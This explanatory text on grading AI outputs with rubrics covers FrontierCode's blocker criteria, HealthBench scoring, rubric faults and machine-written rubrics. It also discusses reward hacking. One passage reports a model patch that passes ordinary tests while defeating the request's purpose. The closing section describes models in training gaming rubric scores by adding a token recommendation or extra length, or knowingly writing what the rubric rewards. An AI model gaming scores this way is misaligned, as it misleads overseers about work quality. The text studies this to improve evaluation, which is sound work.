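Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its benchmark, FrontierCode, grades whether a maintainer would merge a patch, and the agent has to work out some requirements for itself. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote its grading criteria. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that failing one would stop a merge, and a patch that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Meeting many lesser criteria therefore can't make up for failing a decisive one set as a blocker, as it could under a plain coverage score.

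One task calls for a new function, LOG_WARNING(), to replace the scattered code that prints warnings in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output, std::cerr. The user sees the same text as with the approach the maintainers wanted, so the patch would pass an ordinary test. But if somebody later changes LOG_WARNING() to write to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. The request was meant to put control of warnings in one place, and the maintainers made the patch's failure to do so a blocker.

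Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, adds more criteria for what it calls thoroughness. These cover unstated requirements that a careful agent could infer from the request and the surrounding code. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a parallel part, a thorough agent fixes both.

The two approaches would treat the Django issue differently. The rule in SWE-Bench Pro V2 would require the instructions to say that urlize() must still work with the new codes, and few current models would then overlook it. FrontierCode 2.0 could leave that out and fail an agent that didn't look for code depending on escape(). Many of the 32 disputed patches in Shen and colleagues' experiment might count as wrongly failed by a bad test under the first approach and as careless work under the second.

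| Benchmark | Treatment of unstated requirements | A leading score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | States every tested behaviour | Claude Opus 5, 99.4% |
| Longtail-SWE | Clarifies the description and corrects the tests | Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Expects the agent to infer some of them | Claude Fable 5.2, 49.1% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At the launch of FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%. GPT-6 Astra, which solves nearly everything in SWE-Bench Pro V2, scored 42.8%.

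Unstated requirements may not explain this whole difference, because the tasks differ in other ways and a FrontierCode score also falls when a working patch is badly written. A better test would give the same agents the same tasks, once with full instructions and once with shortened ones. Patwardhan and colleagues ran a similar test with office work, and GPT-5 did worse when it had to work out the context.

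Maintainers' judgment also has problems as a standard, since METR's four maintainers rejected many changes that their own projects had merged. Cognition's contributors seem to have been at least as demanding. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, often because closer review had found an overlooked case.

Maintainers may also disagree about how much an agent should infer. FrontierCode penalises patches that change more code than necessary and patches that leave a related bug in place. An agent that fixes the same bug in a parallel part of the program may please one maintainer and annoy another who wanted a small change that was quick to review. The request often doesn't indicate which the maintainer would prefer.

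## Writing rubrics that check the question as well as the content

The maintainers who write FrontierCode's criteria can fail a patch for one decisive fault, no matter how many lesser criteria it meets. A rubric for reports can work the same way, but only if its author has thought about the decision behind the request. Suppose a colleague of the manager hears that a report on Halden is coming and drafts a rubric, with a pass mark of 60%, from a general idea of what such reports contain.

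| Criterion | Points | Market report | Half page of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the size of the packaging market | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tracks the price of cardboard over five years | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Compares the market shares of Halden and its rivals | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Explains the effect of the new recycling rules | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Describes Halden's service to the company | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Every figure matches its source | 4 | 4 | 4 |
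| Score | 14 | 12 (86%) | 6 (43%) |

The market report passes and the half page of advice fails because 8 of the rubric's 14 points are for market facts and none are for answering the question.

### General or request-specific criteria

A general criterion applies to any request. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, lists 73 general criteria, including one that checks whether a response addresses the user's core question directly and clearly near the start. The market report would fail that criterion, as would most answers to a question close to the one asked. But a general criterion can't include a detail specific to one request, such as clause 9. The physicians behind the benchmark therefore used the list only as a reference and wrote 30 criteria for each case. Writing a case took roughly 8 to 16 hours, and a second physician's review took 2 to 4 more.

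Specific criteria can be too narrow. If the rubric requires the report to recommend a particular rival of Halden, a report that finds a better supplier will lose marks. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and professional research tasks, guards against this by treating criteria tied to a particular example as optional unless the request calls for that example.

Han and colleagues use both a fixed list of 101 items and specialists' guidance on each task. The list makes scores comparable across tasks, but the guidance did more to bring judges into agreement with experts.

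### One grade or many

A single overall grade lets a grader penalize a fault that nobody listed, such as six good pages on the wrong subject. But it also lets the grader decide what matters, and the judges that Liu and colleagues studied often had different priorities from the people who wrote the rubric. Scoring separate criteria shows where a report failed, but the total reflects only the criteria that the rubric's writers thought to include.

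Rubric writers often put several requirements into one criterion. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) tested the effect of this on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They split each criterion that an answer could meet by doing "at least one of" several things into separate criteria that shared its points equally, then had the same judge regrade the same answers. Scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points, because an answer that did only one of the things no longer got full marks. Splitting criteria that demanded "all of" several things raised scores by 19 points. The ranking of six models did not change, so bundling matters more when applying a pass mark than when choosing between systems.

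The author may have meant to bundle several reasons into one criterion. Late deliveries alone could justify leaving Halden, so "gives at least one sound reason" might be a better criterion than a separate item for each reason.

### Weights, penalties and must-pass criteria

Ordinary points add up, so a decisive point can need several times the weight of any other to affect the result. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, measured how well 60 expert-written rubrics for office work and programming handle this. GPT-5.5 played five experts per task, who voted on whether each criterion was essential. A criterion counted as core if most of them said yes. If sᵢ is criterion i's share of the total weight, and all weights are positive, a response that fails only the lightest core criterion keeps a share

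R = 1 − min sᵢ, over all core criteria i.

The average was 0.95. This is a worst case by design, and any long rubric will produce a high figure, since failing one of 26 equal criteria leaves 96% of the score. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that the researchers could test, the less essential criteria tended to carry more points. Simulated experts are a weak standard, and in a short rubric the pattern could arise by chance. But real colleagues could hold the same vote in a few minutes, and the Halden rubric's author would learn from it that nobody considers the recycling rules essential.

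Some rubrics also subtract points. In HealthBench, OpenAI's larger collection of 5,000 medical conversations, each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A response's score is its total points divided by the positive points available, and negative results count as zero. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, used 41,180 of these criteria, about 30% of which describe content to avoid.

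Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from tests of their company's medical assistant. A clinician asks about a haemophilia patient whose blood pressure is still dropping after treatment for a bleed. The rubric gives 10 points for immediately telling the clinician to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for the dose of clotting factor, and it deducts 10 for not directing the clinician to emergency help. The assistant mentioned only the fluids, so its total was −3 and its score was zero. If it had also given the dose, it would have scored 5 out of 25, or 20%. Without the deduction, the same answer would have scored 60%.

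The market report contains no false or harmful statements, so penalties for those would not lower its score. A penalty for pages that don't bear on the decision would lower it, but the grader would need to know what the decision is to apply that penalty.

A must-pass criterion puts a ceiling on the score of any output that fails it. If S is the ordinary score and c the ceiling, then

score = S if the output meets the must-pass criterion, and the smaller of S and c if it doesn't.

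"Mandatory" criteria don't always work this way. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls criteria with a weight of 4 or 5 mandatory, but still adds up all the points. On a rubric with 65 positive points, a report that fails a mandatory criterion worth 5 can still score 92%. ClinConsensus gives no credit to a response that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria, but any 10 are enough, so a response can get credit without answering the question.

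One wrong verdict on a must-pass criterion can cap a good report's score. If a judge wrongly fails 10% of sound reports on each must-pass criterion, and the errors are independent, three such criteria would cap the scores of about 27% of sound reports. It therefore makes sense for a rubric to have very few of them.

### The revised supplier rubric

The colleague now asks the manager what the report is for, reads the contract and the delivery records, and starts again. The pass mark is still 60%, and a report that doesn't say whether to renew the contract can score at most 40%. The last column is for a third report, which sets out all the relevant facts but makes no recommendation.

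| Criterion | Points | Market report | Half page of advice | Facts without a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says whether to renew, or on what conditions (must-pass) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Reports the late deliveries that stopped the packing line | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Reports the price rise under clause 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains what the company has to do before March | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Every figure matches its source | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
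| Spends over a page on matters that don't affect the decision | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Score before the ceiling | 20 | 2 (10%) | 13 (65%) | 16 (80%) |
| Final score | | 10% | 65% | 40% |

The market report would fail even without the must-pass criterion, because the points now go to facts that affect the decision. The ceiling changes the result only for the third report. That change is right if the manager wants a recommendation, but not if the manager wants only the facts and will decide alone.

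The must-pass criterion would do little if the colleague just added it to the first rubric, because the market report would pass comfortably with "The company should not renew" added at the end. On the revised rubric, that sentence raises the report's score to only 6 out of 20, or 30%.

The revised rubric also took much more work to write, because its author had to find clause 9 so that graders could check for it. Someone who hasn't read the files could still write "reports any pattern in the delivery records that affects the decision", but the grader would then have to read the records.

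### How experts write and test rubrics

According to the documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the benchmark for an open-source testing toolkit, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians in 60 countries. ClinConsensus counts 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. The Inspect documentation gives the share of criteria in each category:

| What the criterion concerns | Share |
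|---|---|
| Completeness | 39% |
| Accuracy | 33% |
| Context awareness, including asking for missing information | 16% |
| Communication quality | 8% |
| Following the user's instructions | 4% |

72% of the criteria reward content, and 20% concern the user's situation or instructions. Directness has no category of its own. Physicians working without AI scored 0.13 on this benchmark, while physicians who could use AI models from April 2025 scored 0.48. One possible reason is that busy physicians write short answers, which can't earn many of the points for completeness.

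To measure how much graders agree, OpenAI had physicians judge whether responses met 34 criteria that many conversations share. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the 60,896 verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Most cases had two graders, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because the physicians said "met" 77% of the time, this gives a kappa of roughly 0.36. Differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and most of the rest depended on the particular case. GPT-4.1, the automated grader, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other.

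This test has a narrow scope because the physicians' verdicts don't cover criteria that apply to only a single conversation, which make up 85% of those used in *Does the Citation Matter?*

ResearchRubrics has 101 research requests and 2,593 criteria, which took more than 2,800 hours of work. One person wrote each request and its criteria, a second sent back comments until both were satisfied, and a third did the final review. Sharma and colleagues call these people experts, but chose them for a strong technical background and skill in designing tasks, not as specialists in each subject.

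The two largest groups of criteria cover what the request explicitly asks for and what a well-informed person would expect without being told. For example, if a request asks for a comparison and a recommendation, an explicit criterion checks that the report makes a clear recommendation. This balance of criteria seems better than HealthBench's for catching errors of framing, though the two sets of categories don't match closely. Nearly half of the failures Sharma and colleagues recorded were failures to meet unstated requirements or to connect information from different sources.

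Nine annotators graded 303 reports, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of three LLM judges. The F1 scores, averaged over the possible verdicts, were between 0.72 and 0.76 when the only choices were "met" and "not met". Adding "partially met" lowered them to between 0.53 and 0.57. A drop this large is a good reason to prefer yes-or-no criteria, even though agreement usually falls when graders have more options.

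### How rubrics fail

RIFT, a classification of faults in rubrics, grew out of experts' written criticisms of 85 rubrics. Aich and colleagues' version has nine kinds of fault. The examples here apply them to the Halden request:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The report is insightful" |
| Ungrounded verification | "All facts are true", with no source to check against |
| Several requirements in one | Ten points for "clear, accurate and well sourced" |
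| Missing criteria | Nothing checks whether the report answers the question |
| Rigid | The report must compare exactly five suppliers |
| Redundant | Separate points for clear writing and for being easy to read |
| Hackable | A point for each market statistic |
| Misaligned | The criteria grade a forecast of the packaging market |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Five points for headings and one for the recommendation |

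The colleague's first rubric is missing criteria and is misaligned. Measuring agreement between graders would reveal neither fault, because graders can all agree on whether a report gives the size of the market.

These faults may be common even in expert work. Dixit and Hosseini used five language models and an earlier version of RIFT to look for them in HealthBench Professional. A majority of the models labeled 56% of the criteria misaligned or rigid, and flagged 89% of the conversations as lacking a criterion for something the user's message implied.

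Those figures are probably too high. The models agreed closely when they graded answers (kappa 0.74 to 0.88) but hardly at all on which criteria were faulty (0.08 to 0.30). Aich and colleagues tested this kind of check by damaging good rubrics in known ways and asking Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault. It was right 57% of the time, but it identified only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. It also labelled far too many rubrics misaligned. Some of these apparent false alarms may have been correct, since a few of the supposedly sound rubrics had backward weights. Even so, a developer shouldn't discard a criterion just because a model flags it.

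### Rubrics that models write

Having a model write the rubric for each request is much cheaper, but the results are mixed. Yue and colleagues tested this on RewardBench 2, where a judge has to pick the best of four answers. When the small model Qwen3-8B wrote its own criteria first, its accuracy fell from 57.0% to 50.6%. The table shows how Qwen3-8B did with criteria written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger general model, and by Rubric-ARM-8B, a model specially trained to write rubrics.

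| Who wrote the criteria | Focus | Factuality | Safety | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 74.4% | 52.2% | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.4% | 50.5% | 53.4% | 57.0% |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 77.7% | 47.7% | 41.1% | 51.6% |

The criteria slightly improved the judge's accuracy on Focus, the set with answers to adjacent questions, and reduced it on Factuality and Safety. This makes sense because the models wrote the criteria from the request alone, so the criteria can remind a judge what the user asked for but can't specify which false statement to look for in an answer. The benefit may be limited to weaker judges, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly worse on Focus with its own criteria. GPT-4 did better with its own criteria in LLMBar, but it also wrote a reference answer.

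To see what went wrong, Yue and colleagues sampled 200 mistakes by Qwen3-8B from each category and had a language model classify them using RIFT. The most common faults in the rubrics were missing criteria (34.2%) and misaligned or rigid ones (24.1%). The rubrics didn't necessarily cause all of these mistakes, because Qwen3-8B chose wrongly 43% of the time even without a rubric.

Their alternative is to write one set of instructions for a whole category, using 100 examples with known right answers. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 70.5%. But instructions developed for Focus reduced its accuracy on Factuality from 52% to about 41%, and instructions developed for Factuality reduced its accuracy on Focus from 74% to about 69%. Checking framing and facts separately therefore seems better, at least for a small judge. Users of the fact-by-fact method for clinical notes would also have to check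 them separately.

When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand and rephrase criteria that people had written, agreement between judges and annotators fell by about 20 points. The annotators had applied the original wording, so the drop mainly shows that the rewriting changed what the criteria meant. Adding short examples to the criteria, such as the name of a relevant policy, raised agreement by 1 to 4 points.

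None of these experiments compared a complete machine-written rubric with a human-written one for the same request. Aich and colleagues cite work that found differences between the two and warned against treating agreement between judges as evidence that a rubric is valid.

### When the author misreads the request

Graders who use a rubric inherit its author's reading of the request. If ten people grade the market report with the colleague's first rubric, all ten will probably pass it. Without a rubric, one or two of them might ask why the report never mentions renewal. A rubric can therefore raise agreement among graders while making an error of framing harder to notice.

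The obvious remedy is to tell the author and the graders what the output is for. When Malaviya and colleagues tried this with graders, agreement rose by a few percentage points. Evidence from the HealthBench verdicts also supports it. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of physicians disagreeing were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, problems that more information should help with, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. However, this effect explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and nobody added the missing context to see whether physicians would then agree.

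Another remedy is to have the requester write or approve the criteria. ResearchRubrics comes close, because the person who invented each request also wrote the first draft of its rubric. That makes a misreading unlikely, but the benchmark therefore provides little evidence about rubrics written by outsiders, which are what most companies would have. Whether a requester's approval prevents errors of framing remains untested. The manager could easily have struck out the recycling rules and added the recommendation, but couldn't have asked for clause 9 without knowing about it. Approval also wouldn't help with an XY problem, because the requester would approve criteria for the wrong question.

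Rubric writers could also compare several outputs before settling the criteria. Yue and colleagues blame many of the failures in their study on rubrics that were written without seeing the answers and so missed what separated them. In Liu and colleagues' tests, judges did much better when they saw competing reports together. But if every output is a market survey, comparing them will suggest criteria for market surveys, even if the question called for something else. Tang and colleagues saw a similar effect in people, whose idea of a complete summary shifted with the summaries they had just read. It would be safer to write the must-pass criterion before looking at any output and the rest afterwards.

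Dan and colleagues' check on repaired programming tasks could also be adapted. Someone who has seen the request and the files, but not the rubric, would write a short answer. If the requester is happy with that answer but it fails the rubric, the rubric is wrong.

### Training on rubric scores

A faulty rubric does more damage when developers use it for training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several reports for the same request, a judge scores each one against the rubric, and training makes the model more likely to write reports like the high-scoring ones. With the colleague's first rubric, the market report would score 86% and the half page of advice would score 43%, so the model would learn to write market surveys.

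*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) shows that training on rubric scores can work well by the usual measures. The researchers organised evidence from documents into a tree and derived both the request and the rubric from it, so that the two matched. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 9,000 such examples, and it did at least as well as DR Tulu-8B, the closest open model trained on rubrics, with about a thirteenth of the computing time. This method avoids the problem of misreading the request, but when a request comes from a real person, developers have to guess what that person needs.

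A model in training will also learn ways to score well that the rubric's author didn't intend. On the revised Halden rubric, adding one sentence of advice triples the market report's score from 10% to 30%, and learning to add that sentence is easier than learning to read two years of delivery records. Longer reports scored somewhat higher in ResearchRubrics (correlation about 0.24 to 0.28 for two of the three systems), probably because they met more criteria, so training on such scores may favour length. Aich and colleagues suggest training models on sound rubrics and on deliberately damaged ones to compare what they learn, but have not yet done so.

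A model could recognise that the manager needs a decision and still write the market survey that the rubric rewards. Developers could watch for this by keeping some requesters' own verdicts out of training and checking whether those verdicts improve along with the rubric scores.
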